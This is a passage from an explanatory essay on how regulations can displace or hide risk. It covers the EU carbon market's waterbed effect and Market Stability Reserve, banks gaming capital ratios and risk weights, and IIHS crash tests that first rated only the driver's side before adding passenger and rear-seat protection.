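| Dutch minimum carbon price for power stations | 85% | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| German coal phase-out | 55% | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| Dutch tax on flights | 50% | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| German support for renewables | −50% | −1.19 | −0.71 |
| Hypothetical carbon price with dirty imports | 133% | +0.26 | +0.16 |

These figures are rough, and the evidence behind them varies. The Dutch carbon price estimate comes from a model of the electricity market, in which a domestic cut of 26 million tonnes lowers European emissions by only 4 million. The flight tax estimate comes from observed passenger behaviour after the Netherlands introduced the tax in July 2008. Almost two million fewer people flew from Amsterdam while it was in force, and about one million more Dutch passengers used foreign airports. The government abolished the tax after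 a year.

### When an extra policy raises emissions

The hypothetical policy in the last row backfires because leakage exceeds 100 percent. Neighbours never replace all the electricity a country stops producing, because the price rises and people use less. But if the neighbours' plants are dirty enough, replacing part of it can produce more carbon dioxide than the country saved. In one of the paper's examples, leakage is 67 percent when both countries' plants are equally dirty and 133 percent when the neighbour's are twice as dirty.

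A policy can also backfire because it takes effect too late. If a government announces that a coal plant will close in fifteen years, companies expect allowances to be plentiful by then, so the price falls today. They save fewer allowances and emit more, which shrinks the surplus, and the reserve then cancels fewer allowances.

For example, suppose that the EU cancels 4 out of every 10 allowances that companies save in an early period and none in a later one, and that a fall in the allowance price raises emissions equally in both periods. If a plant closes in the later period, this directly cuts emissions by 10 tonnes, but the lower price leads other plants to emit 6.25 tonnes more in each period, a waterbed effect of 125 percent. Total emissions rise by 2.5 tonnes because companies save 6.25 tonnes' worth fewer allowances in the early period, so the EU cancels 2.5 tonnes' worth fewer. If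 the same closure happens in the early period, total emissions fall by 2.5 tonnes.

Willner and Perino blame the way the reserve measures scarcity. Companies save more allowances when they expect a shortage, but the reserve treats those savings as a surplus and takes allowances off the market. Willner and Perino propose using the price as the trigger instead, since it already reflects what companies expect. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem find that when supply depends on the price in this way, a policy's timing no longer matters and the waterbed effect cannot exceed 100 percent. They estimate an expected waterbed effect of only 17 percent for the carbon market that California shares with Québec, which has a price floor and price ceilings.

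### The dispute over size

Sandbag, a think tank that campaigns for stronger climate policy, rejected the waterbed argument in 2016, before the EU had agreed to cancel any allowances. It estimated that in the short term companies would use only a small share of the allowances freed by extra policies, rising from 2 percent in 2017 to 8 percent in 2030. To get these figures, Sandbag assumed that national policies would cut emissions by about 220 million tonnes a year, then estimated how much longer the surplus would last, how far that would lower the price, and how much more companies would emit as a result. Emissions in 2015 were already about 10 percent below the cap and showed no sign of rising to meet it.

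That is good evidence about the short term. But an allowance that nobody uses this year remains valid, and under the law at the time the reserve would eventually have returned it to the market. Sandbag calculated that these returns would start in the 2060s. Its larger claim, that more than 90 percent of the reductions would last, therefore depended on a forecast that future governments would not let companies use such old allowances. The forecast looked right two years later, when the EU limited the size of the reserve, one of the remedies Sandbag had listed.

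Later studies replaced the single percentage with a range that depends on when a policy takes effect and when companies learn of it. The date the reserve stops taking in allowances matters just as much, but nobody knows it in advance, and estimates ran from 2022 to 2048. The earliest estimate was wrong, because the surplus was still large enough to trigger withdrawals at the end of 2025.

Bruninx and Ovaere (2022), in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices*, simulated small cuts in each year from 2020 to 2050, all announced in 2020. Under the 2018 rules, an immediate cut lowered total emissions by nearly its full amount if the reserve kept withdrawing allowances until 2050. Cuts made after the withdrawals ended raised total emissions. The results were more extreme under a reform the Commission proposed in 2021, with a faster-falling cap and new rules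 for the reserve. Depending on the timing, a one-tonne cut could lower total emissions by up to 2.71 tonnes or raise them by up to 2.36 tonnes.

An emissions cut can remove more allowances from the market than it frees, because the Commission counts part of the surplus twice. When the surplus is between 833 million and 1,096 million allowances, the proposal has the reserve withdraw everything above 833 million, so each extra allowance in the surplus leads to one more being withdrawn. The withdrawal runs from September to August, but the Commission counts the surplus at the end of December, when only a third of the withdrawal has taken place. The other two-thirds are still in the surplus, so the reserve withdraws that amount again the following year. One freed allowance can therefore lead the reserve to remove 1.67 allowances from the market, even before prices react.

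Sandbag was right that a fixed cap no longer described the European system well. But its advice that governments could be confident in extra policies was too broad, because a policy announced long in advance can do harm.

### The rules in late 2026

The law now sets a band between 833 million and 1,096 million unused allowances, and the surplus has fallen into it, with the Commission counting 1,023 million at the end of 2025. Carbon Pulse's *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reported that the surplus had dropped below a key threshold for the first time. If the surplus had been above 1,096 million, the reserve would have taken 24 percent of all of it. Instead, the reserve is taking only the 190.5 million above 833 million, between September 2026 and August 2027.

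The EU is also about to cancel fewer allowances. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling them altogether. According to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, the purpose was to keep a larger stock for shortages after the mid-2030s. The member states preferred to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then set the reserve's limit, above which allowances are cancelled, at 800 million, The Brussels Times reported in *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). In October Parliament and the member states agreed to keep cancellation but raise the limit from 400 million to 700 million. Parliament approved the deal by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The old limit applies until the decision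 enters into force, three days after its publication.

The Commission's figures imply that the reserve will hold about 647 million allowances on 1 January 2027. The old limit would cancel 247 million of them, and the new one would cancel none. The reserve should pass 700 million during the spring, so cancellation could resume at the start of 2028. If the surplus is still above 833 million when the Commission next counts it, a national policy that cuts emissions now may still lower the European total by its full amount or more. Below that level, the reserve will withdraw nothing and most of the benefit will disappear. The Commission also proposed a wider review of the trading system in July 2026, which could change these effects again. A national government planning to close a power station therefore can't know how the closure will affect Europe's emissions.

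### When a tonne does equal harm

Even a 100 percent waterbed effect leaves the climate no worse off than before the national law. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere and does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so 40 tonnes from one plant and 60 from a second are as bad as 50 from each. That is why a shared cap is sound. The second plant's extra emissions are displaced from the first, but they don't expose its neighbours to more climate change than anyone else.

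Sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot harm the people who breathe them, so a plant's location matters. Suppose 1,000 people live downwind of the first plant and 10,000 live downwind of the second. If the second plant buys allowances for 10 tonnes of soot from the first, total emissions remain at 100 tonnes, but far more people breathe the extra soot than benefit from the cut. Carbon trading can have the same effect, because a plant that burns more coal emits more of these local pollutants along with more carbon dioxide. For the same reason, closing a coal plant can protect its neighbours' health even if another emitter uses the carbon allowances it frees.

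The evidence on whether trading has concentrated local pollution is mixed. The clearest case of harm comes from the American Acid Rain Program, a national market in sulphur dioxide allowances for power plants. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp, Cropper and colleagues, 2018) compares actual emissions in 2002 with a scenario in which plants did not trade. Health damage was about $2.4 billion higher with trading, because plants west of the Mississippi had sold allowances to eastern plants with more people nearby. Trading saved the industry only about $200 million that year, compared with a uniform emissions standard. The extra damage is relative to the same cap without trading, and the program as a whole cut sulphur pollution heavily.

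Los Angeles had a better result with its trading program for nitrogen oxides. In *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2012) matched plants in the program with similar Californian plants under conventional rules. Emissions fell about 20 percent more at the plants that could trade, and the change did not differ significantly with the income or race of nearby residents.

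Studies of California's carbon market disagree about its effect on disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto, Wander and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity*, found that just over half of the regulated plants in the state emitted more greenhouse gas after trading began. The neighbourhoods where emissions rose tended to be poorer and to have more residents of colour. That was a before-and-after comparison during an economic recovery, so it can't isolate the effect of trading. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023), in *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?*, used unregulated plants as a comparison and modelled where the wind carried the pollution. They found that the gap in pollution exposure between disadvantaged and other communities had been widening before the market opened and narrowed because of it. Their design is stronger,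 but air could still have worsened around particular plants while the average gap narrowed.

A regulator can allow trading in a local pollutant and still restrict where the pollution goes. The Los Angeles program divided the region into two zones and barred coastal plants, whose emissions blow inland, from buying inland plants' credits.

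## Bank capital ratios and riskier lending

Banking regulators require banks to have capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Some borrowers are riskier than others, so two loans of the same size can require different amounts of capital, with riskier assets requiring more. The dimensions here are the size of a bank's capital and the safety of its loans and investments.

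A risk weight is the percentage by which a bank multiplies an asset when it works out its required capital. If a bank has amounts A₁, A₂ and so on of different assets, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, its capital ratio is

capital / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. If a bank has $100 million of mortgages with a weight of 50 percent, its risk-weighted assets are $50 million. It therefore needs $4 million of capital for a ratio of 8 percent and can borrow the other $96 million, mostly from depositors. If it switched to business loans with a weight of 100 percent, it would need $8 million of capital. But if it replaced safe mortgages with risky ones, the weight would still be 50 percent and $4 million would still be enough.

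Suppose the safe mortgages lose $0.2 million in an average year, the risky ones lose $1 million, and losses are five times as high in a bad year. In a bad year, the bank would lose $1 million on safe mortgages and have $3 million of capital left, but it would lose $5 million on risky ones and fail. Raising its capital ratio to 10 percent beforehand would not prevent the failure, because the losses would use up all $5 million of capital which that ratio requires.

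### Riskier loans after the 2008 rescue

The best-known evidence that banks take more risk without lowering their capital ratios comes from the financial crisis. In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks to stabilise them, and invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions. In *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2014; working paper 2012) found that the rescued banks then moved into riskier loans and securities, mostly within the same asset class, so their capital ratios did not reflect the change.

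Duchin and Sosyura read the filings of listed banks to see which had applied for the money. They left out the 17 largest, some of which regulators had reportedly asked to take part. Of the remaining 521 banks, 416 applied, and the government approved 329 and refused 87. The two economists measured how lending changed between 2006–2008 and 2009–2010 in each group, then subtracted the change at the refused banks from the change at the approved banks. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the recession.

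The approved banks might also have had different customers. To rule that out, Duchin and Sosyura used records of individual mortgage applications, including rejected ones, and compared decisions within neighbourhoods of about 4,000 people. They judged a mortgage's risk by its size relative to the borrower's income.

A harder problem was that the government did not choose banks at random. Duchin and Sosyura controlled for each bank's financial condition and, in a separate test, paired each refused bank with a similar approved one. They also used the fact that banks headquartered in the district of a House member on either of two subcommittees involved in the rescue law were more likely to be approved. If a bank's district affects its lending only through approval, the differences in risk associated with those districts show the effect of approval. That assumption is open to some doubt, because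 a bank with a well-placed representative might expect help in a crisis anyway. But the results were similar with and without this method.

| Measure | Change at approved banks relative to refused banks |
|---|---|
| Approval rate for mortgages that were large for the borrower's income | +4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest earned on loans | +1.2 percentage points |
| Holdings of riskier securities | +6.8% |
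| Holdings of lower-risk securities | −11.2% |
| Loans written off | +6.2% |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | +13.6% |
| Volatility of earnings | +33.4% |
| Estimated risk of default | +21.4% |

The approved banks lent to riskier people and, in a separate analysis of large corporate loans, to riskier companies, but they did not lend significantly more in total. The rules gave every mortgage a weight of 50 percent, so a subprime mortgage affected the ratio as much as a prime one of the same size. The shift in securities was probably easier to see in the ratio, because Treasury bonds have a weight of zero and most of the riskier securities do not.

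To estimate default risk, Duchin and Sosyura used a measure called the z-score:

z = (return on assets + capital as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

The z-score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which earnings would have to fall short to wipe out the bank's capital. If a bank earns 1 percent on its assets, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and has capital of 10 percent, its z-score is 11. If its capital rises to 11 percent but the standard deviation rises to 1.33 percent, the z-score falls to 9, so the bank is closer to failure despite having more capital. Investors also treated the approved banks as riskier, since their share prices became more volatile relative to those of the refused banks.

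### What the rescue study cannot separate

Banks that were approved received public money, a higher capital ratio and a sign that the government wanted them to survive. Any of these could have encouraged riskier lending, but only riskier lending caused by the higher ratio would resemble a company relaxing because it has met a safety rule.

Fifty-one banks won approval for the money but declined it, which allows a partial test of whether higher capital ratios led to riskier lending. Their ratios did not rise, yet their lending became riskier by about as much as that of the banks that took the money, so a better ratio can't be the main explanation. Duchin and Sosyura favour moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. On this account, banks took approval as a sign that the government would probably rescue them again. Duchin and Sosyura contrast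 the American program with one in Germany, where authorities forced capital on the weakest 7 percent of banks, which learned from this that regulators thought them unsafe, and risk-taking fell.

Most of the American banks were also well above the capital minimum. The median bank had a ratio of 10.7 percent, and regulators counted 6 percent as well capitalised. A bank at the median could have taken more risk without raising new capital.

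The banks' behaviour therefore looks more like that of drivers with seat belts in Peltzman's account than that of a company short of staff or money. The study is strong evidence that a bank can become more dangerous while its capital ratio improves, but much weaker evidence that meeting the ratio caused the change. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the refused banks, which served as the comparison group, made risky mortgages a smaller share of their new lending. Perhaps these banks had learned that nobody would save them. Their caution may account for some of the 21.4 percent gap in default risk.

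### When banks calculate their own risk weights

An obvious remedy is to use finer weights, so that a risky mortgage needs more capital than a safe one. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, took this approach in its Basel II rules. Large banks could use models approved by their supervisors to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight.

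Germany introduced the system in 2007, and its supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this staggered approval to check whether banks were making their estimates honestly. A German company might have loans from two large banks, one that had already moved its loan to the new system and one that was still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but only the first bank's estimate affected its required capital.

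For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when they were used to set required capital. For a typical loan, the lower estimates cut required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risk was no lower. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that using the default rates that actually followed, instead of the estimates, would have raised required capital for the modelled loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

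When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply rewritten their figures. But the underestimation was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. One possible reason is that loan officers often know unflattering things about a borrower that are hard to put into a model, and the new rules gave banks less reason to record them. The estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital, even for the same borrower.

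Some of this is manipulation of a measure, like the unwanted accounts at Wells Fargo, because the loans were riskier than the banks reported. But banks that adopted the models also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the standard weights, and the new loans had less capital behind them than the rules intended. Behn and colleagues do not assess whether the benefits of the extra credit outweighed the risk of having less capital behind it.

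The models also made banks hard to compare. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, cite a Basel Committee study in which banks' average risk weights for home mortgages ranged from 5 to 80 percent. At an 8 percent ratio, $100 million of mortgages would need $0.4 million of capital at the lowest weight and $6.4 million at the highest. Some of the difference arose because some banks lend to safer borrowers. But when the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models between 2016 and 2021, it made more than 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets.

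### A second limit without weights

After the crisis the Basel Committee added a leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and certain commitments without using risk weights. The international minimum is 3 percent. A bank has to meet both this and the risk-weighted requirement, so the minimum capital it must hold is the larger of the two amounts.

Suppose a bank's model gives $100 million of mortgages a risk weight of 10 percent. Under an 8 percent risk-weighted capital requirement, the bank needs only $0.8 million of capital for them, but a 3 percent leverage ratio requires $3 million. (The two rules define capital slightly differently, which this example ignores.) The bank can no longer reduce its capital below $3 million by underestimating risk. But once it has the $3 million, it can replace the mortgages with riskier assets without needing more capital until their average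 risk weight reaches 37.5 percent, because 8 percent of $37.5 million is also $3 million. Without the leverage ratio, which is meant to make the bank safer, taking on that extra risk would have required more capital.

Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, modelled this incentive and then looked for it in European data. In the model, a bank divides its money between a safer asset and a riskier one with a higher expected return. Under risk weights alone, it adds to the riskier asset until

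extra expected return = extra investment cost + (ρ − μ) × extra capital required

Here ρ is what shareholders must get back, on average, for each euro they invest. Depositors accept less. The bank's expected cost of repaying them a euro is μ, which is just under one because a failed bank does not repay them itself. If ρ is 1.10, μ is 0.999 and the riskier asset needs 10 cents more capital per euro, moving a euro into that asset costs the bank about one extra cent. When the leverage ratio binds, the last term is zero and the bank takes more risk.

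The increase in risk-taking is limited because the risk-weighted rule binds again if the bank goes too far, and because shareholders with more of their own money at stake lose more in a crash. In the model, a leverage ratio never makes a bank more likely to fail. But if it is only slightly stricter than the existing requirement, it can raise depositors' expected losses (which deposit insurance would cover), because the bank has more reason to take risks but hardly any more capital.

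For their empirical test, Acosta Smith and his co-authors used data on 655 EU banks from 2005 to 2014. The Basel Committee first proposed the leverage ratio requirement in December 2009, so they compared banks below the 3 percent minimum with other banks before and after that date. Before 2010, trends in risk-weighted assets did not differ significantly between the two groups. Afterwards, the banks below the minimum increased their ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. The requirement was not yet compulsory, but banks were already preparing for it, and the share of banks below 3 percent fell from 16.8 percent in 2009 to 6.6 percent in 2014.

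The shift towards risk was small compared with the extra capital. Take a bank with $2 million of capital, $100 million of assets and $25 million of risk-weighted assets. If a minimum leverage ratio makes it raise its capital to $3 million, and its risk-weighted assets rise to $27 million, its risk-weighted capital ratio still rises from 8 to 11.1 percent. Acosta Smith and colleagues combined their estimates with records of 252 cases in which banks had failed, needed state aid or merged in distress. They simulated minimum leverage ratios of 3, 4 and 5 percent, and the probability of distress fell in every case, even when they tripled the estimated increase in risk-taking.

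The remedy therefore displaced some safety, but the banks still seem to have ended up safer. The main weakness of this result is that it measures risk by risk-weighted assets, which would not have risen if a bank had replaced safe mortgages with risky ones of the same weight. Duchin and Sosyura found this kind of change. Acosta Smith and his co-authors call the measure imperfect but expect changes in it to follow changes in a bank's true risk. Tripling the estimate allows for a good deal of hidden risk, though nobody knows whether that is enough.

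### Output floors and leverage rules in 2026

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on another limit, the output floor, which directly constrains banks' use of their own models. It requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. In an example from the Committee, a bank's approved methods produce risk-weighted assets of 76, while the standard weights produce 140. The bank must instead use 101.5, which is 72.5 percent of 140. At a capital ratio of 8 percent, its required capital rises from 6.1 to 8.1.

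The floor is a compensatory standard because it applies to the bank's total. A bank whose models are cautious about business loans can still use very low weights for mortgages. The EU limits offsetting between banks in a group by applying the floor to each bank as well as to the group, although a member state can exempt some domestic subsidiaries.

The EU is also introducing the floor slowly, raising it from 55 percent in 2026 to 72.5 percent in 2030. At 55 percent, the figure for the bank in the example would rise only from 76 to 77. Special treatment for some mortgages and company loans can continue until 2032 and possibly 2036. Banks have lobbied to weaken the floor, and in 2026 the European Commission asked in a consultation whether to change it. Arnal and Lannoo oppose changing it and argue that many of the complaints are really about losing an advantage banks had gained from their models.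 The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026 and plans to apply them from January 2027, according to Eurofi (2026), a European financial policy forum.

American regulators proposed a different solution in March 2026. Their plan has no general output floor, but it would stop the largest banks from using their own models for most purposes other than market risk. That would remove most of the problem the floor is meant to solve. It would also make the standard weights more important, and banks could still take more risk without more capital by exploiting differences in risk that those weights leave out.

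The United States has meanwhile loosened its leverage rules. The largest American banking groups previously needed a leverage ratio of more than 5 percent to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and their main banking subsidiaries needed 6 percent to count as well capitalised. Under the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), which took effect on 1 April 2026, both now need 3 percent plus half of a surcharge based on the group's importance to the financial system. For a group with a surcharge of 2 percent, that comes to 4 percent, and the requirement for subsidiaries is capped at that level.

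The regulators justified the change by citing the incentive that Acosta Smith and his co-authors found. When the leverage ratio is the stricter rule, they wrote, a bank can swap a low-risk asset for a high-risk one without needing more capital. They were especially worried that banks would stop trading US Treasury bonds in a crisis, when other investors most need buyers. Opponents replied that banks would put the freed capital into riskier business or pay it out to shareholders. One suggested raising the risk-weighted requirements instead, which would also make the leverage ratio the stricter rule less often, without reducing capital.

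The European evidence supports the regulators' claim that a binding leverage ratio encourages banks to take more risk, but not the idea that lowering the ratio makes them safer. In the simulations, even a 5 percent minimum reduced the probability of distress. The simulations did not cover the Treasury market, though, and a Treasury market that works more smoothly could justify some additional risk to the banks.

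Small American banks can follow a leverage ratio instead of the risk-weighted rules. Regulators lowered this ratio from 9 to 8 percent in April 2026, as Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026) reports, and the change took effect in July. A bank that uses the leverage ratio needs the same capital for a Treasury bond as for a subprime mortgage, and no risk-weighted requirement stops it from moving into riskier loans. But it must hold far more capital to absorb losses than the 3 percent international minimum requires.

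## Crash tests that rated only the driver's side

In crash tests, the dimensions are the seats of a car, and ratings cover only the seats where testers put a dummy. A capital ratio can hide a change in one of a bank's assets because it adds them all together, but crash-test ratings don't combine seats in this way.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, has published crash-test results since 1995. It rates each model good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives the best its Top Safety Pick award or the higher Top Safety Pick+. Its tests are harder than the federal ones. No law requires carmakers to do well in them, but buyers can see the results.

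### A test of the front corner

In the institute's original frontal test, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with 40 percent of its width, on the driver's side. By 2012 nearly every new model had a good rating in this "moderate overlap" test, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these models involved a smaller overlap, where only the front corner hits another vehicle, a tree or a pole, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The impact misses most of the structure designed to absorb it, so the compartment around the driver takes much of the force.

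IIHS therefore added a test in 2012 in which only 25 percent of the car's width hits the barrier, again on the driver's side. At first about 10 percent of vehicles rated good and 40 percent rated poor.

Carmakers responded quickly by reinforcing the occupant compartment, making the fenders absorb energy, or adding parts that push the car sideways off the barrier (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014, *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*). By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

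The institute tested the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver, but many have no front passenger. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged carmakers to work on the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. He hoped they would eventually protect both sides equally.

### Seven SUVs hit on the other side

To see whether small SUVs with good driver-side ratings protected passengers as well, Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven of them. Only one would have rated good. The table also compares intrusion, which is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

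| Model | Passenger-side rating | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | good | slightly more |
| 2015 Buick Encore | acceptable | almost the same |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | acceptable | slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | acceptable | substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | marginal | substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | marginal | 10 inches more |
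| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | poor | 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door opened in the crash, so a passenger could have been thrown out, and the Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off. Only these two models had sides that looked different when engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used a stronger material or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side. An inspector could not have found such a difference without crashing the car.

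Some of the smaller differences may have nothing to do with the test. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the floor on the driver's side, and results vary a little from one crash to the next.

IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Becky Mueller, who led the research, had expected this because carmakers sell many of the same models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the moderate overlap test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had no such reason to prepare the right side for it. Two cars are a small sample, but of the two crash types, the RAV4 protected its passenger badly only in the one that nobody had been testing on that side.

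The passenger's side of these cars appears to be a case of neglect. The study compared the two sides of the same car, so it can't directly show whether the passenger's side had become weaker since 2012. But the known changes strengthened the driver's side, and there is no sign that carmakers weakened the passenger's side to make them. Without the 2012 test, carmakers would have had little reason to prepare either side for a small overlap crash. In the multitask model, k was probably close to zero.

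### Adding the passenger's side

In 2016 IIHS said it might start rating the passenger's side, and in October 2017 it did. A good or acceptable result became a condition of the Top Safety Pick+ award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) gives the results for the first group, all of which had good driver-side ratings. On the passenger's side, ten cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. In the two marginal cars, the Chevrolet Malibu and the Volkswagen Passat, the passenger dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard.

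The comparison with the seven SUVs is loose, because these were cars and most were newer designs. Mueller thought some manufacturers had reacted to the 2016 warning, but she added that their improved airbags also seemed designed for a test the federal government was considering. The two sides were still not equal. The Mazda 6 had 9 inches of intrusion on the passenger's side and 5 on the driver's, but it was rated good overall because its dummies showed no likely injuries.

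A new rating doesn't change a model that is already on sale. Subaru's Outback got a good passenger-side rating in 2017, while its Forester kept the marginal rating from the earlier research through the 2018 model year. IIHS accepted video and data from carmakers' own tests, and audited some of those tests, so that it could rate more models than it had time to crash. By 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested rated good on both sides.

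In 2024 the institute merged the two ratings into one, equal to the lower of the two (IIHS, 2024). Under this rule the 2015 RAV4, with one good result and one poor one, would rate poor. Averaging the results, with good counted as 4 and poor as 1, would have given it 2.5, halfway between marginal and acceptable. Because the lower result counts, each side has to earn the grade on its own, even though buyers see only the combined rating.

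### The back seat

The moderate overlap test had the same kind of gap for much longer, because for 27 years its only dummy sat in the driver's seat. That made sense in 1995, because the main danger in a frontal crash then was that the front of the compartment would crumple, and people in the back were farther from it.

Carmakers then made compartments that barely deform in this test and improved the front seat belts. Pretensioners tighten a belt the instant a crash begins, and force limiters then let out some webbing to reduce the pressure on the chest. In 2022 fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts, or airbags, for the back seat, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). In vehicles from model year 2007 onward, belted people in the back have a 46 percent higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front.

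The 46 percent figure compares the risk of dying in the back seat with the risk in the front, so it can rise while both seats get safer. Suppose that crashes in older cars kill 10 of every 10,000 people in the front and 8 of every 10,000 in the back. If newer cars reduce those numbers to 5 and 7.3, the back seat is safer than it was but 46 percent more dangerous than the front.

IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* (2023) attributes the gap between front and rear protection to better belts and airbags in the front, not to a less safe back seat. In *Rear seat safety*, Durbin, Jermakian and colleagues (2015) studied American crashes from 2007 to 2012 and found that belted rear passengers had the lowest risk of serious injury, 0.3 percent, in vehicles from model year 2007 onward. This is good evidence of neglect, although the 0.3 percent is not adjusted for differences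 in who was riding or how severe the crashes were.

The 46 percent also covers crashes from every direction and people of very different ages. Children up to age 3 were about a quarter as likely to die in the back as in the front passenger seat, and children aged 4 to 8 were about half as likely. For children aged 9 to 12, the risk was 83 percent higher in the back. Durbin and colleagues found no clear difference between the seats for people aged 13 to 54, and a possible increase in risk in the back for people 55 and over. IIHS still advises that the back seat is safest for all children under 13.

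### Evidence that the back seat got worse

Some engineers think changes to the front of the car have harmed people in the back seat. *High strength steels, stiffness of vehicle front-end structure, and risk of injury* (Sahraei, Digges and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier findings that the risk of injury in the back had risen in absolute terms. Better front airbags could not have caused this, but a stiffer front end could. A stiff car crumples less, which protects the compartment, but it also stops more abruptly. People in the front have airbags and force-limiting belts to soften the stop, while many people in the back don't.

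Sahraei and colleagues estimated a car's stiffness by treating its front end as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the crash:

½mv² = ½Kx²

Here m is the car's mass, v its speed, K its stiffness and x the distance it crumples. In the simulation, a 1,740 kg Ford Taurus hit a wall at 56 km/h. At the car's original stiffness of 1,000 newtons per millimetre, the formula gives a crumple distance of about 65 centimetres. For the stiffest version, at 2,356 newtons per millimetre, it gives about 42 centimetres. The simulated risk of a serious head injury to a small woman in the back seat rose from 4.8 to 24.2 percent, and the risk of a serious chest injury rose from 9.1 to 11.8 percent.

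If that happened on the road, it would be displacement of protection, because a change that helped the driver would have made the back seat more dangerous. The trade-off would be physical, like making a car lighter to save fuel, and would not mean that carmakers had relaxed their effort.

The simulation varies only the car's stiffness, so it can't show how much the back seat changed overall. Its stiffest version was also somewhat stiffer than the average car in the 2010 federal tests, which measured 2,037. The rise in stiffness can't all be a response to IIHS, because the trend in the federal tests starts from 833 in 1982, before the institute rated any cars. The injury figures from Durbin and colleagues include the effects of every change carmakers made, and they suggest that the back seat is safer in newer vehicles. Stiffer front ends may still have cancelled part of that improvement in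 head-on crashes. The evidence therefore supports neglect as the main explanation, with some displacement possible.

### A dummy in the back

IIHS first looked at rear-seat deaths in 2014 and was developing a new test by 2019, according to its *Rear-seat occupant protection hasn't kept pace with the front* (2019). In December 2022 it added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child, behind the driver in the moderate overlap test. The first 15 small SUVs tested had all rated good in the original test, but only two rated good in the new one and nine rated poor. The Hyundai Tucson was one of the nine, though an earlier version had been the only SUV to do well on the passenger's side in 2016. Of 13 midsize SUVs tested next, four rated good and six poor.

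The institute then tightened its award rules over three years. The counts below come from its announcements in February or March.

| Award year | Rear-dummy result needed for Top Safety Pick | Needed for Top Safety Pick+ | Top Safety Pick | Top Safety Pick+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | none | acceptable or good | 49 | 22 | 71 |
| 2025 | acceptable | good | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| 2026 | good | good | 18 | 45 | 63 |

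In 2024 a model could still win the lower award with a good result in the original test. The Honda Pilot, the Hyundai Palisade and the Jeep Grand Cherokee all won it this way, a year after they were rated poor in the test with the rear dummy. When IIHS (2025) stopped accepting the original test for the lower award, the total number of winners fell by a third, but the number of models with the higher award rose. All 63 winners that IIHS (2026) listed had a good rating in the test with the rear dummy.

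These totals are an imperfect measure of rear-seat safety because IIHS also changed other requirements, including those for automatic braking. It also adds winners during the year. IIHS reported final totals of 104 for 2024 and 84 for 2025, a drop of about a fifth.

The response is clearer in individual models. Michigan Public's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026) reports that the Hyundai Sonata got the lowest rating in 2023 because of its back seat, and that the 2025 model got the highest after Hyundai added pretensioners and force limiters to the rear belts. Minivans have been slower to improve, although families with children are their main market. Two won awards in early 2024, but none appeared in the award announcements of 2025 or 2026.

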